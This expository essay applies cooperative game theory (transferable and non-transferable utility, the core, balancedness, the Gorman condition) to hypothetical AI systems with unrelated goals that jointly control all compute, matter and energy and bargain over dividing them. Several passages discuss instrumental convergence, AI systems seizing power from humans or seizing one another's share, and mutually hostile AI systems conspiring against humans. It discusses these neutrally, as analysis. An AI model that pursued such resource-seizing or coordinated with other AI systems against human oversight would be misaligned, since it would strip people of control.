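# Non-transferable utility among AI systems with incommensurable goals

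## Coalitions, stable divisions and transferable utility

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of parties can achieve by acting together, and how they might divide the result so that no group prefers to leave. Its founders assumed that the parties can exchange something like money, whose worth to each party stays constant. Utility, the number that measures how far an outcome serves a party's goal, is then *transferable*. Without something like money, it is *non-transferable*. Whether AI systems with unrelated goals would have transferable utility is an open question, and the answer affects whether they could settle on a stable division of resources.

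Three such systems, A, B and C, might together control a pool of compute, matter and energy. A wants theorems proved, B wants telescopes built, and C wants desert turned into forest. None of them cares about the others' projects. Each can use all three resources, though in different proportions. Any two can leave with part of the pool and carry on without the third, so a division of the pool will last only if no two systems would both do better by leaving together.

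Nearly all of the theory comes from economics and mathematics and does not involve AI, so the three systems are an application of it. The theory also assumes throughout that agreements are binding, meaning that a system that promises half of its energy delivers it. The closest experimental work concerns language models. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 2,400 episodes in which language-model agents formed groups, and cites a recent survey that calls cooperative game theory "underexplored" in this area. The paper's model extends hedonic games, where agents care about which group they end up in, and has no common pool.

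### When one number describes a coalition

A *coalition* is any group of parties that can act together, including a single party. All the parties together form the *grand coalition*, written N. Suppose for now that A, B and C have a currency, called credits, and that each can turn credits into progress on its goal at a steady rate. What a coalition S can achieve is then described by one number, v(S), the largest total of credits its members can secure without the others. This is a game with transferable utility, or TU game. Suppose also that a system alone can make nothing, any pair can make 70 credits, and all three can make 120.

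A coalition *blocks* a division if, acting alone, it can make every one of its members strictly better off. If A, B and C get 60, 40 and 20, then B and C get 60 between them but could make 70 by themselves, so they block the division. They could, for instance, take 45 and 25. No pair blocks a division of 50, 40 and 30, because the pairs get 90, 80 and 70 and none could make more by itself. The *core* is the set of feasible divisions that no coalition can block. In a TU game, a division belongs to the core exactly when the payoffs add up to v(N) and the members of every coalition S get at least v(S) between them. In the example, the core consists of the divisions of the 120 credits that give each system between 20 and 50, because the other two must get at least 70, which leaves at most 50.

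The core can also be empty. If each pair can make 90 instead of 70, a stable division can give no system more than 30, because the other two must get at least 90 of the 120. The three payoffs would then total at most 90, so whatever division the three propose, some pair has a reason to leave. From an equal split of 40 each, A and B can leave and take 45 each. C, left with nothing, can then offer A 50 and keep 40. B can then make C the same offer, and the bargaining has no natural end. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, describe a more extreme game in which three people divide a dollar by majority vote. Any two of them can take the whole dollar, so every division leaves some pair with less than it could take.

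Kaneko and Wooders point out that a TU game rests on two separate assumptions. The first is that the rules allow side payments, which are transfers of money on top of whatever else the parties agree. The second is that each party's utility has the form u(x) + m, where x is the outcome and m is the money the party gains or loses, so an extra unit of money is worth the same however much the party already has. Either assumption can hold without the other. Two AI systems might both put a constant value on energy but have no way to ship it, or they might be able to ship anything but share no good whose value stays constant to both.

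For human parties, Kaneko and Wooders justify the second assumption as an approximation that is reasonable when payments are small relative to what each party already owns and money can buy things outside the game. Neither condition holds if the three systems are dividing all the compute, matter and energy there is, because the transfers are large and nothing is left outside the game to buy. Utility could still be transferable between them, since a goal might be *linear in resources*, with each extra unit worth as much as the last. But the usual reason for assuming transferability does not apply, so the assumption needs a separate argument.

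### When it takes a set

Suppose there are no credits, A and B together control 100 units of compute, and x units give either system a utility of √x. If A has everything, the utilities are 10 for A and 0 for B. Moving 36 units to B changes them to 8 and 6, so A loses 2 and B gains 6. Moving another 28 units changes them to 6 and 8, so A loses 2 again but B gains only 2. The ratio of B's gain to A's loss changes as compute moves, and total utility varies between 10 and about 14.1.

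We need a set, not a single number, to describe what A and B can achieve together. For any coalition S, the set V(S) contains every combination of utilities that S can reach for its members. For A and B, it contains all non-negative pairs (a, b) with a² + b² ≤ 100, along with any pair obtained from these by lowering a, b or both. The curved outer edge is the *utility frontier*, where neither system can gain without the other losing. A game that requires such sets is called a non-transferable utility (NTU) game.

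Blocking works as before, except that the sum of the members' utilities no longer determines whether a coalition can block. For example, one proposal gives A and B utilities of 7 and 7, and another gives them 9 and 5, so both total 14. On their own, A and B can reach only utilities whose squares sum to at most 100. They can block the first proposal, since 49 + 49 = 98 leaves room for both to gain, but not the second, since 81 + 25 = 106 exceeds the limit. TU games are the special case in which V(S) contains every combination whose sum is at most v(S), so the frontier is straight.

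The frontier's curve is an artefact of the utility scale when the systems choose among certain outcomes, but not when they choose among gambles. If each system's utility is squared, the frontier becomes a straight line and compute appears to transfer utility perfectly. The core doesn't change, because blocking depends only on which outcomes each system prefers. But a system with utility √x prefers 50 units for certain to a coin toss between 0 and 100, while the expected value of its squared utility is the same for both. Kaneko and Wooders therefore also require neutrality towards risk in money before the form u(x) + m can represent preferences over gambles. When the systems need several resources in different proportions, there may be no rescaling that straightens every coalition's frontier at once.

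John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory in 1944, assumed side payments and fully transferable utility. Their solution was the *stable set*, a set of divisions that meets two conditions. No coalition has a reason to move from one division in the set to another, and from every division outside the set, some coalition has a reason to move to one inside it. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) extended stable sets to games without side payments, according to the bibliography *Bezalel Peleg*. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) did the same for the core, which Donald Gillies had been the first to define explicitly. Aumann let v(S) be the set of results a coalition can achieve because, as in the example, a single number cannot characterise them.

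Removing side payments also exposed an ambiguity in the words "can achieve". They could mean that a coalition has a joint plan that secures certain utilities whatever the outsiders do, or only that, for each thing the outsiders could do, it has some reply that secures those utilities. The two readings give the same v(S) when side payments are allowed, but Aumann showed that they can differ without them. So if C can interfere with A and B after they leave, V({A, B}) may depend on whether A and B must commit to a plan before they know what C will do.

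### The test for a stable division

In a TU game with three parties, a short calculation shows whether the core is empty. A division in the core must give A and B at least v({A, B}), and likewise for the other two pairs. Each system appears in two of the three pairs, so adding the three demands counts every payoff twice:

2 × v(N) ≥ v({A, B}) + v({A, C}) + v({B, C})

The grand coalition must therefore make at least half of what the three pairs make in total. If each pair makes 70, half the total is 105, so the grand coalition's 120 is enough. It is enough for any amount up to 80 per pair, but at 90 the grand coalition would need 135.

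The halves are *balancing weights*. A *balanced collection* is a family of coalitions with non-negative weights such that, for each party, the weights of the coalitions containing it sum to 1. The weights can be pictured as shares of working time. If A, B and C each split their time evenly between the other two, all three are fully occupied and none has two jobs at once. The three pairs, each with weight 1/2, therefore form a balanced collection. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) describes balanced collections as generalised partitions, a partition being the case where every weight is 1. In a less obvious example with four parties, party 1 spends a third of its time with each of the others, and those three spend their remaining two thirds working together.

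A TU game is *balanced* if, for every balanced collection, the sum of the values v(S), each multiplied by its weight, is no greater than v(N). By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a TU game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced. The calculation above proves one direction for three parties, since it shows that no division can satisfy every pair if the pairs' weighted values add up to more than v(N). The other direction is harder because it requires proving that every balanced game has a division that satisfies all coalitions.

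Mizutani, Lee and Nishino (1994) credit Olga Bondareva with the proof, in 1962, using the duality theorem of linear programming. The proof starts with the problem of finding the smallest total payoff that gives every coalition S at least v(S). The dual problem is to find the largest weighted total of coalition values that any balanced collection can produce, and the two problems have the same answer. If that answer is no more than v(N), the grand coalition has enough to satisfy every coalition. Lloyd Shapley took up the same condition in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

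With three parties, if merging never makes coalitions worse off, the three pairs are the only collection that needs checking. The list grows quickly with more parties. In *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability*, Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025) generated all the minimal balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection, for up to seven parties. Previously, their number was known only for up to four. The list depends only on the number of parties, so it can be reused for every game of that size.

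Balance can also be defined for games with non-transferable utility (NTU). Such a game is balanced if, whenever each coalition in a balanced collection can secure its own members' part of a combination of utilities, the grand coalition can secure the whole combination. Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core.

### Three meanings of "incommensurable"

Incommensurable things lack a common measure, but Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The word can mean at least three things when applied to AI systems' goals, and these meanings have quite different consequences for how a pool is divided.

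Incommensurability can mean that the utilities of different agents have no common unit. This is true of all von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whoever the agent is. Such a utility function represents an agent's choices among gambles, but its zero point and unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, works through a case with two people and two units each of two goods. From amounts x and y of the goods, one person gets a utility of x² + 2y and the other x⁴ + 3y. The two utilities have their largest sum, 22, when the second person has everything. If the first person's scale is multiplied by 100, which changes none of that person's choices, the sum is largest when the first person has everything.

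A joint total of utility is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the scales, but the good y still works as money between these two. On any choice of scales, the giver loses four times as much utility by handing over four units as by handing over one, and the receiver gains four times as much. Shubik concludes that utility can be transferable without being comparable. The core does not require comparison either, since it depends only on whether each party would itself be better off leaving. So the lack of a common unit of utility does not by itself rule out a currency, though it is sometimes given as the reason AI systems with alien goals could not compensate one another.

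"Incommensurable" can also mean that the agents value no outcome in common. A does not value telescopes or forests, and B and C do not value theorems. Unlike the lack of a common unit, this is not true of agents in general, since most people share at least some ends with most others. It is a more serious obstacle, because no system could produce a final good that another would accept for its own sake. But all three can use compute, matter and energy as means to their own ends, so they might be able to compensate one another with these resources.

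Finally, "incommensurable" can describe gaps in a single agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves the word for cases where neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. Its standard example, from Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would have to beat the musical one, and to many people it does not seem to. An AI system with such gaps would have no ordinary utility function, because the expected utility theorem assumes that an agent can rank any two options. The sets V(S) would then need a different definition. The theory of NTU games assumes that each party's preferences are complete, so when the parties are AI systems with unrelated goals, it deals mainly with their lack of a common unit and of shared ends.

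## The case that resources serve as a common currency

A, B and C have no ends in common, so none of them could compensate another with theorems, telescopes or forests. On the most optimistic view, this hardly matters, because all three can use compute, matter and energy and would accept these instead, much as people with different goals all accept money. If an extra unit of a resource is also worth the same to a system however much it already has, then the systems have transferable utility (TU), and a single number again describes what each coalition can achieve.

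Writers on AI risk have given fairly good arguments that every AI system would want, and so accept, resources. The further claim that resources would transfer utility from one system to another at a constant rate depends on the shape of each system's utility function.

### Resources as payment

Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow a better outcome. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot doesn't value money for its own sake, but it could use money to buy chess books and tutors, and extra compute to run its algorithms. Omohundro also suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals, for instance to promote a marketer's products. He thinks a system would normally protect its goals above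 all else, so if he is right, a system that poor might trade almost anything for resources.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the argument a mathematical form. In its model, an agent acts in a universe divided into separate regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Extra resources only widen its choice of actions, so they never hurt it, and they help whenever its best plan includes an action it could not take without them. This is true whatever the agent wants to happen in the regions, but it does not establish how much the extra resources help. One more unit of energy might help A a great deal and B hardly at all, and the next unit might help each of them by a different amount.

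Both works contribute to a debate about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. The debate is mostly about whether AI systems would seize power from humans, but the idea can also be used to support a common currency. This use is fairly safe because it needs only the less controversial part of the idea, that some things would help to achieve a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates this claim from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that the leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point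 of permanently disempowering humanity.

Someone who thinks resources would work as a currency can accept all of this. To take energy in exchange for a building site, B has to find energy useful, but it doesn't have to want energy above everything else. Thorstad himself hopes to be paid every month, and that doesn't require him to put money above everything else. His objection would matter here only if a system had some other aim that ruled out accepting the resource offered.

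In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) raises a problem that bears more directly on payment. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and counts resources as a form of power. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give unless we know something about its goals. Two payments could be impossible to rank for this reason if one were mostly compute and the other mostly energy. The problem doesn't arise with a single resource, because a system with ten units can leave one idle and do anything it could do with nine. Ten units are therefore at least as good as nine for any goal that depends only on what the system can do with its own holding.

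In economic terms, compute and energy would be commodity money, like gold or silver, which people accept partly because they have a use for it. Shubik mentions that money is easy to store and transport, but compute is hard to store, since nobody can save an idle hour of processor time for next year. The three systems might have to pay one another in claims on future compute, which would have value only because their agreements are binding.

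### Putting every goal in the same units

Suppose that compute is the only resource and that each goal is linear in it. An extra unit lets A prove 4 more theorems, B build a fifth of a telescope and C plant 30 hectares of forest. If 10 units move from A to B, A loses 40 theorems and B gains 2 telescopes, with no obvious way to tell which change is larger. But we can divide each system's utility by its yield per unit of compute. A's utility then falls by 10 and B's rises by 10, and the same holds for a transfer of any size between any two systems. This rescaling changes none of the systems' choices, even among gambles, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. In the rescaled game, v(S) is the number of units of compute that coalition S can secure, and utility is transferable.

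Economists sometimes rescale people's utilities to make them transferable. *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns* (2024) models workers who differ in how much they care about their relative position. An extra dollar of wages raises a worker's utility by 1 + 2x, where x depends on that worker's preferences, so a dollar that moves between teammates is worth more to one than to the other. Because 1 + 2x doesn't depend on what the team produces or how its members split it, dividing each worker's utility by 1 + 2x makes utility perfectly transferable within the team.

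The systems would not need to understand one another's goals to trade. Suppose B owns an archive that would let A prove another 200 theorems. A could prove the same number with 50 more units of compute, so it would trade up to 50 units for the archive. If B would accept 30, any amount in between leaves both better off. B has to know how much compute A is offering, but not what a theorem is or why A wants to prove one.

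Kaneko and Wooders define a party's willingness to pay as the most it would give for a change. They also state a condition that this amount must meet if utility is to be transferable. A party that is indifferent between two outcomes that come with different sums of money must stay indifferent when the same extra sum is added to both. A meets this condition if the archive is worth 50 units to it whether it holds 100 units or 100,000.

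A currency is especially useful when the parties want something they can't split. Shubik imagines two people who inherit a painting worth 100 to one of them and 80 to the other, and almost nothing to either if they cut it in half. Without money, they could toss a coin for it, which gives them expected utilities of 50 and 40. If they have enough money, and each has linear utility for it, the first can keep the painting and pay the second 45, for example. This leaves them with 55 and 45, so both do better than with the coin toss.

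According to *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022), utilities become comparable between people once each person's utility is rescaled so that money enters it with a coefficient of 1. But this rescaling only lets us compare how many units of compute A and B would give up for the archive. If A learned to prove twice as many theorems with each unit, its rescaled utility from a given amount of compute would not change.

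*Two-Person Bargaining* also stresses that the game theorist Roger Myerson's definition of transferable utility requires a commodity that players can "freely" transfer among themselves. Theorists usually assume that each party has enough money to make the payments it wants to make. If A held only 20 units of compute, it could not give B the 30 units B asks for in exchange for the archive, even though the archive is worth 50 units to A. A could still promise B some of its future compute, if it expected to have any. When compute is the only thing to divide, running out is not a problem, because no division in the core leaves a system with less than it could secure alone.

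### What full transferability requires

The rescaling works because the goals are linear. Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that with three or more players, utility is transferable without restriction if and only if each player's utility is linear in money. The equivalence does not hold for two players.

With only two systems, a resource can transfer utility one for one even if neither system's utility is linear in it. Suppose A and B share 10 units of compute. A gets a utility of x² from x units, so each unit is worth more to it than the last, while B gets 20x − x², so each unit is worth less to it than the last. If B has everything, A's utility is 0 and B's is 100. Moving one unit to A changes them to 1 and 99. When they have 5 units each, the utilities are 25 and 75, and moving another unit to A changes them to 36 and 64. The total is always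 100, so whatever one system loses, the other gains.

Now suppose that C takes 4 units, leaving 6 for A and B. If B has all 6 and gives one to A, A's utility rises from 0 to 1 but B's falls from 84 to 75, so B loses nine times as much as A gains. The two curves matched before only because A's holding determined B's. Once C's holding can vary, A might have 1 unit while B has 9, 5, or none. For every transfer to balance, an extra unit must be worth the same to A and B whatever each holds, so both utilities must be straight lines with the same slope.

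Two AI systems could therefore have fully transferable utility through a lucky match between their goals, and lose it when a third system joined them. With A, B and C all present, transferable utility requires all their goals to be linear in compute, at least over the amounts they might exchange.

Linear utility for money is implausible for people over a wide range, and Shubik agrees with Daniel Bernoulli in rejecting it. In Bernoulli's example, which Shubik recounts, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of money if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, and someone with linear utility for money should give everything they have for one turn. Most people would pay very little. But this is evidence about people, and whether an AI system's goal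 would be linear in resources remains an open question.

### Why the core needs less

A stable division doesn't depend on linear goals, which helps the currency view. Suppose that each system cares only about its own holding of one divisible resource and always wants more of it. A coalition can then block a division exactly when it can secure more units than its members receive. If it can, it can share out the surplus so that every member is better off. Conversely, if every member is better off, each must hold more than before, so the coalition must have secured a larger total. Both steps depend only on whether members are better off, not on how much.

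Suppose the three systems can together secure 12 units, any pair can secure 8, and a single system can secure nothing. In a stable division each pair must have at least 8 units, which leaves at most 4 for the remaining system. Since the three holdings must add up to 12, each system gets exactly 4, and (4, 4, 4) is the only division in the core. If each pair could secure 9 units, no system could have more than 3 in a stable division. The three holdings would then add up to at most 9, not 12, so the core would be empty.

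The systems' utility functions can have different shapes. Suppose that x units give A a utility of 5x, B a utility of √x and C a utility of log(1 + x). With 4 units each, they have utilities of 20, 2 and about 1.61. B and C could leave with 8 units, but they already have 8 between them. If they moved a tenth of a unit from C to B, B's utility would rise to about 2.02 and C's would fall to about 1.59, so C would refuse. The same is true of the other two pairs, because one member can gain only if the other loses.

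If someone instead proposes to give A 5 units, B 4 and C 3, B and C have 7 units between them but can secure 8 by leaving. If they leave and take 4.5 and 3.5, B's utility rises from 2 to about 2.12 and C's from about 1.39 to about 1.50. If pairs could secure 9 units, A and B would reject even the equal division, since they could leave with 4.5 each. We reached the same conclusions by counting units. The total of the three utilities, by contrast, is a poor guide to stability. It is highest, at about 60, when A has 11.99 of the 12 units and B has the rest, but B and C would block that division.

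Strictly speaking, this is a game of non-transferable utility (NTU). When pairs can secure 8 units, B and C can reach utilities b and c that satisfy b² + e^c − 1 ≤ 8, a set with a curved frontier. As with the earlier square-root utilities, rescaling straightens the frontier without changing the core. Squaring B's utility gives B's number of units, and raising e to the power of C's utility and subtracting 1 gives C's. *The Pond Dilemma*, following Legros and Newman (2007), calls a frontier *TU-representable* if increasing transformations of this kind can make utility transferable. The simplest such transformation is dividing a linear utility by its yield per unit. Kaneko and Wooders warn that some solution concepts other than the core depend on the utility numbers themselves, so rescaling could change the outcome under some rules for dividing the pool.

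As an argument about AI systems, this is much stronger than one that requires linear goals. Nobody would have to know how quickly the value of compute declines for A or B. It would be enough to know how many units each coalition could secure, provided that four assumptions hold:

- *Each system cares only about its own holding.* If C's forests spread mist over B's telescopes, B could receive more compute than before and still be worse off.
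- *There is one resource.* A pair that leaves might get more compute but less energy, and then no count of units determines whether its members gain, unless all the systems use the two in the same fixed proportions.
- *No goal is satiable.* If C has no use for more than 3 units, a coalition that offers it a fourth does not make it strictly better off, and so cannot block.
- *No system gains from gambling.* Suppose A and B each had a utility of x². With 4 units each they would have a utility of 16, but if they left and tossed a coin for their 8 units, each would have an even chance of 64, or 32 on average. They would block (4, 4, 4), even though they can't secure a single extra unit.

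The last assumption holds for the three utilities in the example, because none of those systems would prefer a gamble over compute to a guaranteed amount equal to the gamble's average. It would fail for a system that needs a large amount of compute before it can make much progress on its goal. For example, a system whose goal is to settle one very hard conjecture might prefer a small chance of getting the whole pool to a guaranteed third of it.

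### The divisible pie in writing on AI conflict

Writers on conflict between AI systems often assume a single divisible resource, usually to simplify some other argument. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a Center on Long-Term Risk article on how bargaining between powerful AI systems might fail, describes two actors bargaining over territory that they can divide in many ways. One makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the other rejects it, they go to war. The article gives the hypothetical example of AI systems bargaining this way over the resources of space. People who argue informally that mutually hostile AI systems would still conspire against humans also tend to assume that the systems could divide the gains.

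The article raises the concern that the two actors may disagree about what counts as an acceptable offer. Suppose that there are 100 units of territory and that war would leave each actor with the equivalent of 30. Any division that gives both more than 30 is better for both than fighting. But if one has committed to refusing anything below 60, and the other to refusing anything below 50, they will fight. A perfectly divisible resource that both want, and that either could use to compensate the other, does not prevent this.

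The same problem can arise with three systems. When each pair could secure 8 of the 12 units, only one division was stable. If each pair can secure only 7, the core contains every division of the 12 units in which no system gets more than 5, and so each gets at least 2. A, B and C would each like 5 units, but the resource gives them no way to choose among these divisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because agreeing on a rule for choosing is itself a bargaining problem in which each rule favours someone.

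If every system would accept a resource as payment, every system also has a reason to seize it. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways for a system to get resources that others hold. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than they could get by force or other means. Cooperative game theory can account for force when defining what a coalition can secure, but it assumes that agreements are binding. If A could sign an agreement and later seize B's share, the agreement would be less secure because both of them value compute.

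Equal shares of territory can also differ in value to the same system, because one region of space may be rich in energy and another in matter. A might give up three units of the matter-rich region for one unit of the energy-rich region, while B would want to trade the other way. The two systems would need an exchange rate between the regions before they could treat the whole territory as a single resource.

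## The case that no constant exchange rate between goals exists

An energy-rich region and a matter-rich region have a fixed exchange rate only if systems A and B would both accept that rate whatever they already hold. The argument against such a rate is that real pools contain several resources, and different goals need them in different proportions. The rate at which the systems can trade progress on one goal for progress on another therefore depends on how they have divided the pool so far. This makes dividing the pool a game of non-transferable utility (NTU), even if every goal is linear in every resource.

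The theorems behind this argument are about consumers and households, but they extend fairly easily to AI systems because the proofs use only what each party gains from resources.

### One unit of compute and one of energy

Suppose A and B divide one unit of compute and one of energy between them. A's utility is 2 × compute + energy, and B's is compute + 2 × energy. If A holds everything, A's utility is 3 and B's is 0. To raise B's utility, A should give up energy first, because a unit of energy adds 2 to B's utility and takes only 1 from A's, while a unit of compute adds only 1 to B's and takes 2 from A's. Once A has handed over all its energy, both utilities are 2, and A has only compute left to give.

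| Division | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A holds everything | 3 | 0 |
| A has given B half the energy | 2.5 | 1 |
| A holds the compute, B the energy | 2 | 2 |
| A has also given B half the compute | 1 | 2.5 |
| B holds everything | 0 | 3 |

The utility frontier is straight from (3, 0) to (2, 2), where B gains 2 for every 1 that A loses, and straight again from (2, 2) to (0, 3), where B gains only ½ for every 1 that A loses. Giving B half a point of utility therefore lowers A's utility by 0.25 before the corner and by 1 after it. Changing the unit of either utility would multiply both slopes by the same factor, so one would still be four times the other. The rate changes even though neither goal has diminishing returns, because A first gives up what it needs least.

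An equal split of both resources gives each system 1.5. Each then holds half a unit of the resource the other needs more, and if they swap these halves, both reach 2. Barter is enough for this swap because both gain. A and B need a currency only when one of them has to accept a loss, and in that case they have no constant exchange rate. In *Assortative Matching in a Non-transferable World*, Legros and Newman (2002) write that partners without transferable utility can't separate the size of their surplus from its division.

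Energy passes Shubik's test for money because a unit is worth 1 to A and 2 to B however much they hold, and compute passes too. Energy fails as a currency only because A runs out of it at the corner. This did not matter when the systems had one resource to divide, but with two it bends the frontier. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* makes a similar point about people with limited money. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2015), in *Is utility transferable?*, likewise have to assume that every member of a household holds some of the good that serves as money.

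If A and B had 100 units of energy along with their one unit of compute, the frontier would be straight from (102, 0) to (2, 200) and would bend only on the short stretch from there to (0, 201). According to *A Survey of Theories of the Family* (Bergstrom, 1995), economists usually call utility transferable in such cases because the frontier is straight over the range that matters. So the case against a constant exchange rate is strongest when the systems have several resources and none is plentiful enough to cover the transfers they want to make.

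### One rescaling for every pool

Bergstrom shows that rescaling utilities can straighten any single downward-sloping frontier between two parties. One such rescaling replaces A's utility a with a/(a + b) and B's utility b with b/(a + b) at each point on the frontier. The new utilities always add up to 1. For example, (2, 2) becomes (½, ½) and (2.5, 1) becomes (5/7, 2/7). Transferable utility is therefore a restriction only if the same rescaling has to work for a whole range of pools.

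When a third system, C, is present, a rescaling that makes utility transferable between A and B has to work for every pool of resources C might leave them. Suppose the three systems share 2 units of compute and 2 of energy, and C might take one unit of each, one unit of energy alone, or one unit of compute alone. Suppose also that some rescaling works in all three cases, so that every rise in B's rescaled utility comes with an equal fall in A's.

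- *C takes one of each.* A and B have one unit of each, and their frontier includes (2, 2) and (0, 3). B's rise from 2 to 3 must therefore have the same rescaled size as A's fall from 2 to 0. Call this size s.
- *C takes one unit of energy.* A and B have 2 units of compute and 1 of energy, and their frontier includes (4, 2), (2, 3) and (0, 4). A's fall from 4 to 2 matches B's rise from 2 to 3, so it also has size s. B's rise from 3 to 4 matches A's fall from 2 to 0, so it has size s too, and B's whole rise from 2 to 4 has size 2s.
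- *C takes one unit of compute.* A and B have 1 unit of compute and 2 of energy, and their frontier includes (3, 2) and (2, 4). A's fall from 3 to 2 must then have size 2s.

But A's fall from 3 to 2 is only part of its fall from 4 to 2, which has size s. No rescaling can satisfy all three cases, so A and B have no transferable utility, even though both goals are straight lines.

### The Gorman condition

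According to *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?* (Bergstrom and Varian, 1985), game theorists like transferable utility because they first defined several well-known solutions only for games that have it. Economists distrust it because it does not fit most economies in which people exchange goods. The paper identifies exactly which of these economies it does fit.

Their answer uses *indirect utility*, the highest utility a party can reach if it has wealth m and can buy resources at prices p. Subject to some regularity conditions, an exchange economy has transferable utility if and only if every party i has an indirect utility of the form

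v_i(p, m_i) = α(p)m_i + β_i(p)

Economists call this the *Gorman polar form*, after W. M. Gorman. The term β_i(p) can differ from one party to another, but α(p) is the same for everyone, so at given prices one more unit of wealth must add the same amount to everyone's utility, however rich they are. Bergstrom explains that everyone must therefore spend that extra unit in the same way, even if they spend the rest of their wealth quite differently.

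A and B fail this condition. A spends all its wealth on compute unless compute costs more than twice as much as energy, and B spends all its wealth on energy unless energy costs more than twice as much as compute. When both resources cost 1, an extra unit of wealth is worth 2 to each system. If the price of compute rises to 2, the extra unit is worth 1 to A and still 2 to B. If energy costs 2 and compute costs 1, the extra unit is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. No single α(p) fits both systems, and changing units would not help, because the ratio of the extra unit's value to A to its value to B changes with prices.

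Transferable utility requires more than a divisible good that everyone wants, but it doesn't require utility to be linear in some good. Bergstrom complains that some economists miss the first point and others miss the second. For an example without linear utility, suppose that A needs 10 units of compute just to run, and B needs 10 units of energy. Beyond that, each system's utility is the square root of the product of its spare compute and spare energy. A pool of 30 units of each leaves 20 of each to spare. In an efficient division, A gets the same share of the spare compute as of the spare energy. If that share is a quarter, the utilities are 5 and 15, and if it is half, they are 10 and 10. The total is always 20. Any other pool that covers the basic needs also gives a straight utility frontier with the same slope.

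This example belongs to a family that Chiappori and Gugl (2020) examined in *Transferable utility and demand functions*. The parties can have different minimum needs for private goods, but they must divide any further spending in the same proportions. Chiappori and Gugl conclude that transferable utility is most restrictive in limiting how much preferences can differ within a group.

For systems with unrelated goals, the difficulty then lies in the resources they need rather than in the goals themselves. A system that cares only about theorems and one that cares only about telescopes still have transferable utility if both would spend their next unit of wealth on the same mix of compute and energy. But there is no particular reason to expect two unrelated projects to need the same mix. Proof search, for example, probably needs more computation per unit of matter than building telescopes does.

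### Goods that several systems share

Chiappori and Gugl also extend the condition to public goods, which everyone in a group uses at once, such as a defence against asteroids shared by three AI systems. Let X be the amounts of the public goods and ρ_i what party i has left to spend on private goods. Utility is transferable if and only if every party's best attainable utility has the form α(X, p)ρ_i + β_i(X, p), again with the same α for all. Utility can therefore remain transferable when a public good makes private wealth more valuable, provided it does so equally for everyone.

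In an example from Bergstrom, the rate at which two people can trade utility is not constant. They have 3 dollars between them. They can spend all of it on private consumption, or pay 2 dollars for a shared good that doubles the value of the first person's private consumption and quadruples the value of the second's. Without the shared good, their utilities add up to 3. With it, they have one dollar left, which yields a utility of 2 if the first person spends it or 4 if the second does. If the first person's utility is to be above 1, the second gets more without the shared good, and if it is to be below 1, the second gets more with it. The first person therefore gives up 1 unit of utility for each unit the second gains when the first person's utility is above 1, but only ½ when it is below 1.

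Chiappori and Gugl prove that under transferable utility, a group buys the same public goods in every efficient division, so its members can decide what to buy before they argue over shares. The converse is false. In one of their counterexamples, a couple always buys the same amount of the public good and has a straight frontier, but the husband and wife give different weight to one of two private goods. If his weight is 3 and hers is 1, and that private good becomes sixteen times as expensive, the wife must give up twice as much utility for each unit the husband gains. A straight frontier therefore doesn't guarantee that the exchange rate stays the same when prices change.

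### Other ways the rate can vary

Even with a single resource, diminishing returns make the rate depend on how much each system holds, as with the earlier square-root utilities. With several resources, the value of one can also depend on how much a system has of another. Shubik gives an example with two traders. The first gets utility xy from amounts x and y of two goods, and the second gets y − (x − 4)². An extra unit of y always adds 1 to the second trader's utility, so that trader could use y as money. It adds x to the first trader's utility, so it is worthless if that trader has no x. Energy might likewise be worthless to a system that has no processors to run on it.

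Satiation can remove the exchange rate altogether. Suppose C wants to reforest a particular desert and already has all the compute it can use for this. If A wants part of the desert as a building site, no amount of compute would compensate C for the lost land. A would have to offer something else that C could still use, which may not exist.

Thresholds leave gaps in the frontier of efficient divisions. Suppose A and B share 10 units of matter, A's utility is linear in matter, and B wants one telescope that takes 8 units. Fewer than 8 units are worthless to B, so the only efficient divisions give A all 10 units, with utilities of (10, 0), or give B exactly 8 and A the other 2, with utilities of (2, 1). A coin toss between these gives expected utilities of 6 and ½, and by varying the odds the systems can reach any point on the line between them. They could then compensate each other with better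 odds of getting the matter, provided both are willing to gamble and neither backs out after losing.

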